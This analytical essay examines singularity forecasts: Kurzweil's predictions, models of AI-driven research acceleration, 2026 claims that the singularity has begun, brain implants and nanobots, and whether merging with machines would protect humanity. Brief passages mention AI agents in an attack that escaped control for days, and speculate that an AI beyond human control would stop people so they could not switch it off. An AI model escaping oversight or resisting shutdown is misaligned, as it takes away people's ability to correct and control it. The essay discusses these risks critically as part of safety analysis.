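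The physicist Theodore Modis objects that Kurzweil mistakes S-curves for exponentials. An S-curve rises quickly at first and then levels off near a ceiling, which is hard to predict from the early growth. If machine intelligence starts at 1 with a growth rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of 100, it reaches 6.9 after four years, compared with 7.4 for an exponential. Nobody could reliably tell those apart in messy data. After ten years, the S-curve has reached 60 and the exponential 148.

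Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but expects a new one to begin as each old one flattens. Past successions are some evidence for this, but don't guarantee a successor to today's chips. Modis also wrote in 2021 that the exponential trend implied about five milestones as important as the transistor or the internet over the previous 20 years, and that he could find none. He wrote this before AI chatbots became widespread, and any such count depends on what people consider important.

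In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the more scientists learn about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes. He called this the "complexity brake". It was a reasonable point about reverse-engineering the brain, but developers have since built very capable systems by training large neural networks that they only partly understand. The brake may still apply to improving those networks, in which case it would lower the exponent in the equation.

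Kurzweil's best-known chart is also disputed. It plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, with the time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time until the next milestone on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The milestones fall roughly on a straight line, with the gaps between them shrinking towards the present. The writer Kevin Kelly showed that a chart built this way puts the singularity at "now" whenever it is drawn. Someone in 1900 would have listed many inventions from the previous century and few from the tenth, so progress would have seemed to accelerate towards 1900.

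Critics also accused Kurzweil of choosing convenient milestones. He replied by plotting events from 15 lists that other people had compiled, and these fit a straight line too. This is a good answer to those critics, but it doesn't answer Kelly's objection, because everyone who compiles such a list knows more about the recent past.

The case is much stronger for computing alone. Between 1986 and 2007, the world's general-purpose computing capacity per person doubled about every 18 months, while its storage capacity took 40 months to double. Economic growth did not follow either curve. The economist Robert Gordon points out that it slowed around 1970 and again after the 2008 financial crisis. A trend in chips is therefore not enough to predict when new medicines or brain implants will arrive.

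### Do improvements get harder to find?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for an explosion rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. He divides the hypothesis into three claims: machines will become able to improve their own general intelligence, this intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and the result will be machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The first claim could be true without the others, as in the r = 0.5 column.

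In one defence, the philosopher David Chalmers assumed in 2010 that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. After 25 generations, the latest machine is nearly 11 times as good as the first. But if the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, no machine will ever be more than about 21% better than the first. The argument requires the first case to be closer to the truth, and Thorstad thinks its defenders haven't shown that it is.

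He gives several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. Good ideas become harder to find. Doubling chip density, for example, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A single slow step can hold up a whole project. Hardware runs into physical limits. And exponential increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance, as in chess programs.

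These are sound reasons to doubt Good's "unquestionably", but they don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Better AI can do more AI research, whereas better chips did not give chip companies more researchers. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get steadily harder to find (β above zero), provided the new artificial researchers more than make up for the difficulty.

### What could better software do by itself?

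In early 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that this was plausible even if the supply of computing power stopped growing. Davidson and Houlden then tried to estimate how dramatic the result would be. They imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The amount of thinking rises 900-fold, but the company has the same computers for running experiments, so Davidson and Houlden expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32.

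Progress then keeps speeding up if the returns to research are above 1 and slows if they are below 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate these returns by starting with a measurement from computer vision and adjusting it step by step.

| Consideration | Returns to research after adjustment |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
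| Improvements after the main training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| No growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines that would open up new methods | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen by about 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close enough to 1 that any one of several adjustments could change the answer. It would fall below 1 without the doubling in the second row. Davidson and Houlden therefore give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and estimate a chance of about 60% that progress accelerates after the initial jump.

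Acceleration would also have to end. They guess, partly by comparing machines with people, that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before reaching its limits. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 calculations, and they assume that training their artificial researchers takes 10^28. In their simulations, returns fall steadily as software approaches the limit.

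Davidson and Houlden estimate a roughly 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a roughly 20% chance of at least ten. Three years of progress at recent rates means a thousandfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better methods. A rival six months behind would then be as far behind as one that trails by about 18 months today. That gap might give the leader a decisive advantage in some areas, but progress at this pace would still be much slower than the transitions of days or weeks that Bostrom considered plausible in 2014. The estimates also assume that nobody pauses to understand what the systems are doing or to check that they are safe.

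A reader of the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* objected that many of its inputs are guesses, some from just five employees of AI companies, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence. Davidson and Houlden, who wrote the paper, themselves call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The model is most useful for showing which quantities need to be measured.

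One open question is how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that accounting for limited computing power cuts the returns to research to about a third of their previous value, which puts them below 1. They propose testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress. If computing power is as limiting as they estimate, a company of AI researchers would spend much of its time waiting for experimental results.

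Surveys also show disagreement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth within two years of human-level machine intelligence.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research for economists to try to measure the effect. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more staff or computers. They avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work because people use it for anything from a slight feedback effect to complete automation.

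Their answer depends on the product of three numbers. The first is the return to research, which they put at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much capability a doubling of efficiency adds, which is about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. The third is how much research effort each extra point adds. For the loop to sustain itself, each point must add about 15%, so that the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency roughly double research effort.

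Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. To reach the threshold, adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues had no direct measurement of this, so they looked at a longer period. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. This is a compounded gain of only 9% a point, and reaching the threshold over the same period would have required roughly a ninefold gain in total.

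The fourfold figure is probably too high, which makes the conclusion safer. But 9% is an average, and recent points may raise productivity more than earlier ones did. If the first eight points had multiplied productivity by 1.5 and the next eight by 2.67, the total would still be fourfold, but each of the later points would have added about 13%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

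An acceleration could also stop soon after it began. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If each part accounts for half the cost of training, making one free only halves the total. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

They think an acceleration is more likely to come first in narrow skills, such as improving code or proving theorems, where a computer can check an answer quickly. That would be less dangerous than the usual paperclip scenario, in which the machine also has to be good at persuasion, strategy and running factories. But it would make the merger scenario harder to achieve, because brain surgery and medicine take years to test, and software could improve much faster than the technology for merging with it.

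Growth also faces outside limits. New methods may need larger computers, and companies may run short of money to build them. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. But more capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, and this second loop could strengthen the first.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. The figure also doesn't measure speed. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

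Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's coding moved from people writing it themselves, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents writing entire files. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems. Shivam's *AI singularity explained* lists other results from the company. In one test, Mythos Preview sped up training code 52-fold on average, compared with about fourfold for a skilled person. On an open-ended safety problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the available performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

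Choosing what to work on is closer to the part of research that people still control. Anthropic compared decisions by its researchers with decisions by its models, and Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The improvement is real if the comparison was fair, but Anthropic was testing its own models. The company also says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose its own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable".

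People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took longer with AI tools but believed the tools had saved them time. Those tools are now old, so the result is weak evidence about today's productivity, but it is a reason to distrust a figure like "four times" when it comes from a staff survey. In a 2026 METR survey, technical workers reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times.

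The time between models has shrunk. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, but across 2026 the gap between its leading models fell to about 60 days. An intelligence explosion requires shorter generations, but companies decide what counts as a new model, and more frequent releases may contain smaller improvements.

### Has the singularity begun?

Several people who run AI companies said in 2026 that it had. Their critics often disagreed with them about the meaning of the word as well as the evidence.

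| Speaker | Position in 2026 | What "singularity" seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (May) | Humanity is in the "foothills" | A transformation still to come |
| Elon Musk (22 July) | "We are in the Singularity" | He didn't say |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI (25 July) | It has arrived | Accelerating progress, with AI helping to improve AI |
| Nick Bostrom (July) | "First stirrings" of recursive self-improvement | A point of no return that people might not notice |
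| Stuart Russell (July) | It has not arrived | Machines taking over AI research |
| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist | "Not actually there yet" | Technological growth beyond human control |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic (17 October) | "The singularity is here" | Science moving too fast for people to follow |

In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), ABC News took Altman to mean that AI had become able to improve itself. Altman was more careful in 2025, when he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and said that this was different from a system updating its own code without people. Russell doubted that Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, because Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Russell has the better case if "singularity" is used in Good's sense, and Cunningham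 and colleagues' estimate supports him. Altman's claim is plausible if the word just means accelerating progress, but it is then much less remarkable.

Clark (2026) made the most detailed case in *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*, a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He cites solutions that AI proposed to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He expects science as a whole to speed up after half a century in which ideas seemed to get harder to find. In May, he had estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028, so he was presumably not claiming in October that one already existed.

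Clark's examples are good evidence that AI can contribute to frontier science, but they don't show that science as a whole has sped up. Progress could still be slow in fields that depend on clinical trials or large experiments. Clark also co-founded a company that sells these systems, and he acknowledged in the same newsletter that he both narrates AI progress and helps cause it.

Marcus complained that the people making such claims in the summer hadn't defined their terms. This was a fair criticism of Musk, but Clark later gave a definition. The Week also quotes Marcus as saying that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off", and that greed is the main reason they don't. James Barrat, who has long written about the dangers of AI, cited the Hugging Face attack as evidence that AI had already "slipped from our control". OpenAI eventually contained the agents involved, so Marcus is right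 about the systems of 2026, though the attack lasted for days.

Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole, where a traveller can cross the point of no return without noticing anything unusual. If he is right, the fact that ordinary life continues is poor evidence that we haven't crossed that point. But he also said that current systems lack the ability to keep learning from experience, and that working with one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A company can get around this by training another model, but each round takes time and computing power, and people can still decide not to start it.

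## What does Kurzweil predict, and can the technology deliver it?

Kurzweil's forecast requires AI to match and then pass human intelligence, and engineers to connect it to human brains so closely that people think with it. AI has advanced about as quickly as he predicted. The connection depends on surgery, neuroscience and machines small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels, and these have advanced much more slowly.

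### The forecast

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The first was physics and chemistry, and the second was life, which stored information in DNA. In the third, some animals evolved brains, and in the fourth, people invented ways to keep information outside their heads, from papyrus to hard drives. He thinks we are still in the fourth. He predicts that in the fifth, brain–computer interfaces will merge human thought with digital technology, and that in the sixth, our intelligence will spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into "computronium", matter that computes as densely as possible.

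Kurzweil's fifth epoch starts when an AI passes the Turing test, in which judges question a machine and some people by text and try to identify the machine. He expects this by 2029, under the strict rules of his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. He also expects digital copies of particular people by about the end of this decade. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, explains that such a copy, which he calls "You 2", would draw on the messages, photographs and videos the person has left online.

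Kurzweil expects microscopic robots called nanobots to enter the brain through the capillaries in the 2030s. They would connect the upper levels of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles language and abstract thought, to computers in distant data centres. By then the non-biological part of a person's mind would have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. By 2045 people would have extended their minds "many millions-fold". In 2024 he told Science Friday that he was keeping the 2045 date, and that AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

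Kurzweil gave the same two dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), but much of the rest of his forecast has since changed.

| | 2005 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles | About every year | About every sixteen months |
| Nanotechnology matures | In the 2020s | In the 2030s |
| Main route to human-level AI | Reverse-engineering the brain | Training large neural networks |
| Gain by 2045 | Machine intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005 | Human minds extended many millions-fold |

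The last row compares the total power of machines with the gain for each person, which are different things. But *Machines of Loving Grace* also quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 we would multiply "our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with machines. The new forecast is lower than that by a factor of several hundred, depending on how many millions he means.

Kurzweil also changed what he meant by the singularity. In 2005 he called the merger only a "precursor" to the singularity, which would come when unenhanced people could no longer follow technical progress. In 2024 he defined the singularity as the merger itself. The new definition excludes an AI that outpaced everyone without merging with anyone, which the old one arguably included.

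### Does the arithmetic work?

A million-fold gain takes about 20 doublings, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. Kurzweil's sixteen months is how long it takes for the amount of computing a dollar buys to double. This agrees with his statement that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote the second book as when the first came out, which is 13.5 doublings in roughly 18 years, or one every sixteen months.

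Computing power would double just under 16 times between 2024 and 2045, a gain of about 55,000-fold. At the same rate, a million-fold gain would arrive in about 2051. If computing power doubled every year, as Kurzweil thought in 2005, that gain would arrive in 2044. The slower rate should have made his predicted date later, unless something else made up the difference.

People could make up the shortfall by spending 18 times as much on computing, and better software could get more out of the same machines. Kurzweil's connected brains would also start with a gain in the thousands. Going from a thousand-fold to a million-fold gain takes only ten doublings, or a little over 13 years, so his arithmetic works if people are connected by about 2032. If they are connected in 2035, the gain reaches about 180,000-fold by 2045.

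Electricity is a bigger problem. Kurzweil estimated in 2005 that matching a human brain takes 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so a million-fold gain would take 10²². Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision calculations a second and draws 700 watts. One enhanced person would need ten million of these chips, which would draw seven gigawatts, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

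Chips will become more efficient. If their efficiency doubled every two years until 2045, the person would need about 2.4 megawatts. Kurzweil mentioned estimates of the brain's computing power 100 times lower than his own, which would reduce the figure to about 24 kilowatts, roughly what 20 American homes use. A rich person could afford that. Supplying everyone alive with that much power would take about ten times the energy the world now uses, unless people left most of their extra mind switched off most of the time.

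### Would more computing make people more intelligent?

Kurzweil infers greater intelligence from greater computing power without much argument. In his introduction, he predicts that people will augment themselves with "millions of times the computational power that our biology gave us". A few pages later, he says the same process will expand "our intelligence millions-fold". Intelligence has no agreed unit, and there are other reasons to doubt that the second claim follows from the first.

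Kurzweil's main evidence comes from evolution. MIT Sloan reports his view that the neocortex expanded about two million years ago and that connecting it to the cloud would let it expand again, this time without a skull to limit it. The argument has some merit. Human brains are only about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, but people have done far more than three times as much with them, so another enlargement might also bring disproportionate gains. However, an elephant's brain is about three times as large as ours, so size isn't enough, and nobody knows how to organise an artificial addition to a human neocortex so that it helps.

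In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that when they trained language models with more computing power, the models' errors in predicting the next word shrank slowly and regularly. Their measure of error fell in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so a million times as much computing roughly halves the error (10⁻⁰·³ ≈ 0.5). Halving the error can make a large practical difference, but the improvement is far from proportional to the increase in computing power.

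The biological part of the mind could also slow down the rest. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, as Kurzweil points out, while digital circuits run at billions of cycles a second. If one in every hundred steps of a person's thinking still had to happen in the brain, making the other 99 a million times as fast would make the whole process only about 100 times as fast. People could avoid this by leaving more of the thinking to the machine, but at some point they would just be waiting for its answers.

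Anyone who asks a chatbot a question on a phone already uses computers that perform many more calculations than Kurzweil attributes to a brain, and this doesn't make the person thousands of times as intelligent. To do more than a phone does, a brain–computer interface needs to carry much more information, or carry it in a form that the brain can use as its own.

### Brain implants in late 2026

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known implant. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads into the brain, and electrodes on them pick up the activity of nearby neurons. Software works out what movement the person intends and turns it into a computer command. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) lists 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, and invites people with paralysis in all four limbs to join a study lasting about six years.

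Neuralink first implanted its device in a person in January 2024. It had 21 participants two years later, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), and more than 30 by November 2026. That month the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it permission to run a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026), stresses that the implant is still experimental and doesn't cure paralysis or restore natural speech.

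Musk had expected faster progress. On 31 December 2025, he posted that Neuralink would start "high-volume production" in 2026 and make surgery almost entirely automatic (*Elon Musk*, Becker's Hospital Review). Eleven months later, the number of participants had grown by perhaps ten or slightly more since January.

The early implants also had mechanical problems. Some threads pulled out of the brain of the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, and Musk said 10 to 15% of the implant was working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* gives the figure for the next patient. Neuralink then changed its methods and reported better signals in 18 of the 20 people who followed Arbaugh. It also reports no serious harm from the device, but these are the company's own figures.

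Synchron puts electrodes inside a blood vessel, so its surgeons don't have to open the skull. In June 2026 it was preparing its own pivotal trial, according to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026). Neuralink, however, claimed in November that its trial was the first in the United States. Paradromics gave its first long-term implant to a woman with motor neuron disease who has difficulty speaking. The company eventually intends to use the same technology for "direct AI interaction", but its current study focuses on restoring speech and computer control.

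These devices have already improved some people's lives a great deal. People who can't move or speak can use them to write, play games or feed themselves with a robotic arm. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes people who typed by trying to move their fingers. The faster of the two got 1.6% of words wrong. Neuralink's participants have typed faster by a similar method, and Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives Neuralink's target speed for a new trial that aims to restore speech. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* reports an earlier result from Stanford, where researchers decoded a woman's attempts to speak.

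English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Assuming five letters per word, the speeds convert to bits per second as follows.

| Method | Words a minute | Approximate bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted finger movements (Brown) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech (Stanford) | 62 | 5.2 |
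| Neuralink's target for speech | 140 | 11.7 |

Moving a cursor gives similar rates, although researchers calculate the bits differently. The best of three volunteers in a 2017 Stanford study managed 3.7 bits a second. One Neuralink participant has exceeded 10, slightly better than the 8 to 10 that Neuralink gives for an able-bodied person using a mouse. The record has nearly tripled in about nine years.

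Paradromics reports a much higher rate, over 200 bits a second, from tests that ran for ten months after it implanted its device. But those tests seem to predate the company's first long-term human implant. They suggest the hardware can carry a lot of information, but don't show that a person can communicate at that speed.

### Is the brain itself the slow part?

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, estimated in 2024 that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. An expert typist, for example, manages about 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second at one bit each. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in other activities, such as playing video games and solving puzzles. The senses, by contrast, take in around a billion bits a second. Over a 16-hour day, 10 bits a second comes to 72 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph on a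 phone.

If Zheng and Meister are right about what sets the limit, a better implant won't help a healthy person much. They suggested that Musk could use a telephone instead, since engineers designed it to carry speech and people can't communicate much faster than they speak. An implant still helps someone with paralysis, because it restores communication speed lost to illness or injury.

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that the brain works at much more than 10 bits a second. A typist's brain also keeps her upright and corrects the path of each finger many times a second, but the estimate counts only which letters she chooses. This is a fair criticism of any claim about the whole brain, but it doesn't help the merger scenario much, because a faster connection to the part of the brain that balances the body wouldn't give anyone better ideas.

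A stronger answer available to Kurzweil is that he wants to add "layers of virtual neurons" that work with the neocortex as its own parts work with one another, rather than have people send messages to the cloud as they would by telephone. Those parts exchange far more than 10 bits a second. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of the brain, and people don't experience the traffic between them as sending messages.

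That answer requires going from 1,024 electrodes to 200 million, an increase of about 195,000-fold, or 17.6 doublings. If the number of channels doubled every year from now on, implants would reach 200 million in 2044, in time for Kurzweil's date. But Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled only about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, reaching 200 million would take 123 years.

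A new technique could beat the old trend, but Neuralink's human implant hasn't done so yet. NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes a device with over 1,000 electrodes in the British study, about the same as in the 2023 brochure. The device in these trials only records. Kurzweil's version also needs to send information into the brain in a form that neurons can use, and nobody knows how a computer would write a complex thought into a neocortex.

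Merge Labs, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, believes today's electrodes won't be enough. In January 2026, it announced plans to raise the bandwidth of brain–computer interfaces by several orders of magnitude without putting implants into brain tissue. It wants to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. Its aims are closer to Kurzweil's than those of the other companies mentioned here, but a research plan isn't evidence that the method will work in people.

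### From medical nanoparticles to nanobots

Kurzweil expects the merger to come from nanobots delivered through the blood rather than from surgery, which would have to be performed on billions of people and repeated whenever the hardware needed replacing. Most of his forecast for the 2030s therefore depends on nanobots.

It isn't clear how big Kurzweil's nanobots are meant to be. In 2005 he described them as the size of blood cells, but in a 2024 interview quoted by PC Gamer he called them "robots the size of molecules". A red blood cell is about eight thousandths of a millimetre across, thousands of times the width of a small molecule. A robot as small as a molecule would have no room for a power supply, a transmitter and a computer, so the 2005 description is the more charitable one.

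Doctors already inject people with particles about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 used fatty particles of this size to carry genetic instructions into cells, and some cancer drugs travel in similar packages. These particles drift with the blood and break down after delivering their contents. They have no motor and can't receive commands, so their success is weak evidence that anyone can build a robot of that size.

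Researchers can steer objects larger than nanobots. In 2025 a group at ETH Zurich used magnets outside the body to guide magnetic capsules through the blood vessels of pigs. The capsules were up to about two millimetres wide, too large to enter the capillaries that Kurzweil's nanobots would need to reach, which are less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide.

A group led by Deblina Sarkar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology came much closer the same year. They attached electronic devices about the size of a cell to immune cells and injected them into the veins of mice. The immune cells carried the devices across the barrier that protects the brain and settled in an inflamed area, where the researchers powered the devices with infrared light and used them to stimulate nearby neurons. This shows that electronics can reach a brain through the blood without surgery. But the devices depended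 on the immune cells to navigate, and the cells needed inflammation to guide them. The devices also couldn't record from neurons or exchange data with a computer.

Size would be a problem even for a perfect nanobot. One robot the size of a red blood cell for each of the neocortex's roughly 16 billion neurons would add up to only about a third of a teaspoon, so the brain has room for their total volume. But to keep their connections, the robots would have to stay in place in capillaries so narrow that blood cells pass through in single file. The alternative is to leave the capillaries and move between the brain's cells, but the neuroscientist David Linden thinks the gaps there are too small. Most are tens of millionths of a millimetre wide.

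None of this breaks a law of physics, and AI might speed up the research considerably. But nobody has built the first generation of these nanobots, and they would need years of tests in animals and then in people. Paradromics will follow its first participant for six years. If each generation of nanobots needed a study that long before the next could begin, about three generations would fit before 2045.

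### How good are Kurzweil's forecasts?

In 2010 Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions about 2009, most of them from a book he published in 1999, and counted 127 (86%) as correct or essentially correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge the 1999 book's predictions for 2009, and they rated roughly two-fifths as true or weakly true. They later rated about a quarter of its predictions for 2019 as true or weakly true, and more than half as plainly false.

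Much of the disagreement is over what counts as correct. A prediction that people will wear computers in their clothes could be marked right if such clothes are on sale, or wrong if hardly anyone has bought them. Kurzweil was scoring his own work and had a reason to be generous, so the volunteers' scores are probably closer to what a reader in 1999 would have understood him to mean. But a percentage alone understates his record, because many of his predictions were bold, and someone who predicts only obvious things can easily score 100%.

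Kurzweil's best forecast is his 1999 prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. At the time, many experts thought this would never happen. Even in a 2018 survey, AI experts' overall forecast for human-level machine intelligence was about 2060. By May 2022, the forecast on the website Metaculus matched his date. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, and the judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires much longer conversations, so this result doesn't settle it, but few people would now call 2029 absurd.

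Kurzweil was right about the direction of progress in computing but overestimated its speed. He wrote in 2005 that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations a second around the end of the decade, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy the same power by 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a $699 graphics card from that year, performed about 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations a second, so $1,000 bought less than a two-hundredth of what he expected. The shortfall is smaller, but still there, if we count the faster, less precise arithmetic that AI uses.

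Small errors in a growth rate compound over time. If computing per dollar had doubled every year from 2005, it would have grown about 262,000-fold in 18 years. Kurzweil's own figure for the actual increase is 11,200-fold, or about one doubling every sixteen months. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that computing per dollar had grown a billion-fold since he was a student and would do so again in the next 25 years. At one doubling every sixteen months, it would grow about 440,000-fold in those 25 years, less than a two-thousandth of his forecast.

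Kurzweil's forecasts have been least accurate on biology and nanotechnology. In 2005 he expected biotechnology to peak in the 2010s, by which time we would be able to overcome most major diseases and dramatically slow ageing. He also expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and cheap table-top machines in the 2020s that could make almost anything from raw materials. The medical advances and the brain models didn't happen. The table-top machines have a few years left, but none is close. Nautilus complains that Kurzweil seems to believe progress runs in a straight line, when its history is full of dead ends. This is unfair to his work on computing, where new chips did keep replacing old ones, but it describes his nanotechnology forecasts well.

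The merger of humans with AI depends mostly on fields where Kurzweil's predictions have a poor record, which makes it more likely that AI will advance faster than the technology for merging with it. Kurzweil could reply that the AI would then design the nanobots. That is possible, but the AI would still have to test them on people.

Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that during the coming decade simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life much as smartphones do. This prediction will be easier to check than a million-fold gain in intelligence. Billions of people own a smartphone, while Neuralink had just over 30 participants in November 2026, all of them in medical trials.

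## Would merging with machines protect humanity?

Several people who worry about superintelligent machines have proposed joining them. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is dangerous because it would be a separate agent, far more capable than people.
2. If people merge with AI, it will no longer be separate from them.
3. So merging will remove the danger.

If they are right, the merger scenario is a defence against the paperclip scenario as well as a forecast.

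Kurzweil gives the mildest version of the argument for merging. In TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he says "It won't be us versus AI," because he expects AI to become part of us. On this view, people would have no more reason to fear AI than to fear their own memory.

Altman was more worried in his 2017 blog post *The Merge*. He thought that two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so a merge was "probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise people might turn out to be only the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. He used "merge" loosely, for anything from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. Years later he was still writing that "the merge happens slowly", as quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*. In January 2026 OpenAI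 invested in Merge Labs, the brain-interface company he co-founded, which raised $252 million in all, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup*.

Elon Musk makes a similar case for Neuralink. In a Dubai speech reported by ITPro, he said that a fast connection to the brain would help people achieve symbiosis with AI and "maybe solves the control problem". He thought the main obstacle was speed, because computers can handle a trillion bits a second and people only about ten. In an interview with Axios, he compared our prospects with those of gorillas and chimpanzees, which live in zoos and small patches of jungle because humans, who are cleverer, took the rest. AIChief's *Neuralink's Long-Term Goal*, a summary of a report in The Verge, reports that he testified in court that Neuralink's main purpose is AI safety.

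Altman and Musk have each helped found companies that build advanced AI and a company that aims to connect people to it. Both stand to profit if the public decides that AI is unstoppable and that people should merge with it, though they may still be right.

### Is separateness what makes AI dangerous?

The superintelligence that Bostrom hoped for in 2003 would be separate from people and far more capable than they are, but it would be philanthropic and cure their diseases. A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because its goal doesn't include human welfare and it has the power to pursue that goal. Connecting it to someone's brain wouldn't change the goal or take away the power.

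Altman's comparison with rival species has the same weakness. People are far more intelligent than dogs and control the relationship, but the two mostly get along because people like dogs. Two species fight when they want incompatible things, so merging protects people only if it changes what the most powerful agents want or makes people powerful enough to stop them.

Merging with machines might help protect humanity because an enhanced person would start out with human values, including affection for particular people. Nobody would have to work out how to train those values into her, whereas a neural network's goals come out of training in ways that developers only partly understand. But this helps only if her values continue to govern the combined mind, and only if she is enhanced before a badly trained machine takes over.

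### The sixteen-year gap

Even if Kurzweil is right about both 2029 and 2045, machines will become as capable as people sixteen years before people are fully enhanced. If his nanobots first reach the brain in 2035, nobody will have the connection for the first six of those years, and people will have only part of it for the other ten.

Machines would keep improving in the meantime. Kurzweil estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles every sixteen months. At that rate, a given budget would buy about 23 times as much in 2035 as in 2029, and 4,096 times as much in 2045. He could reply that newly connected people would have access to the same computers and would catch up at once. But an AI that had already escaped human control would have a reason to stop people before they connected, because enhanced people would be better at switching it off.

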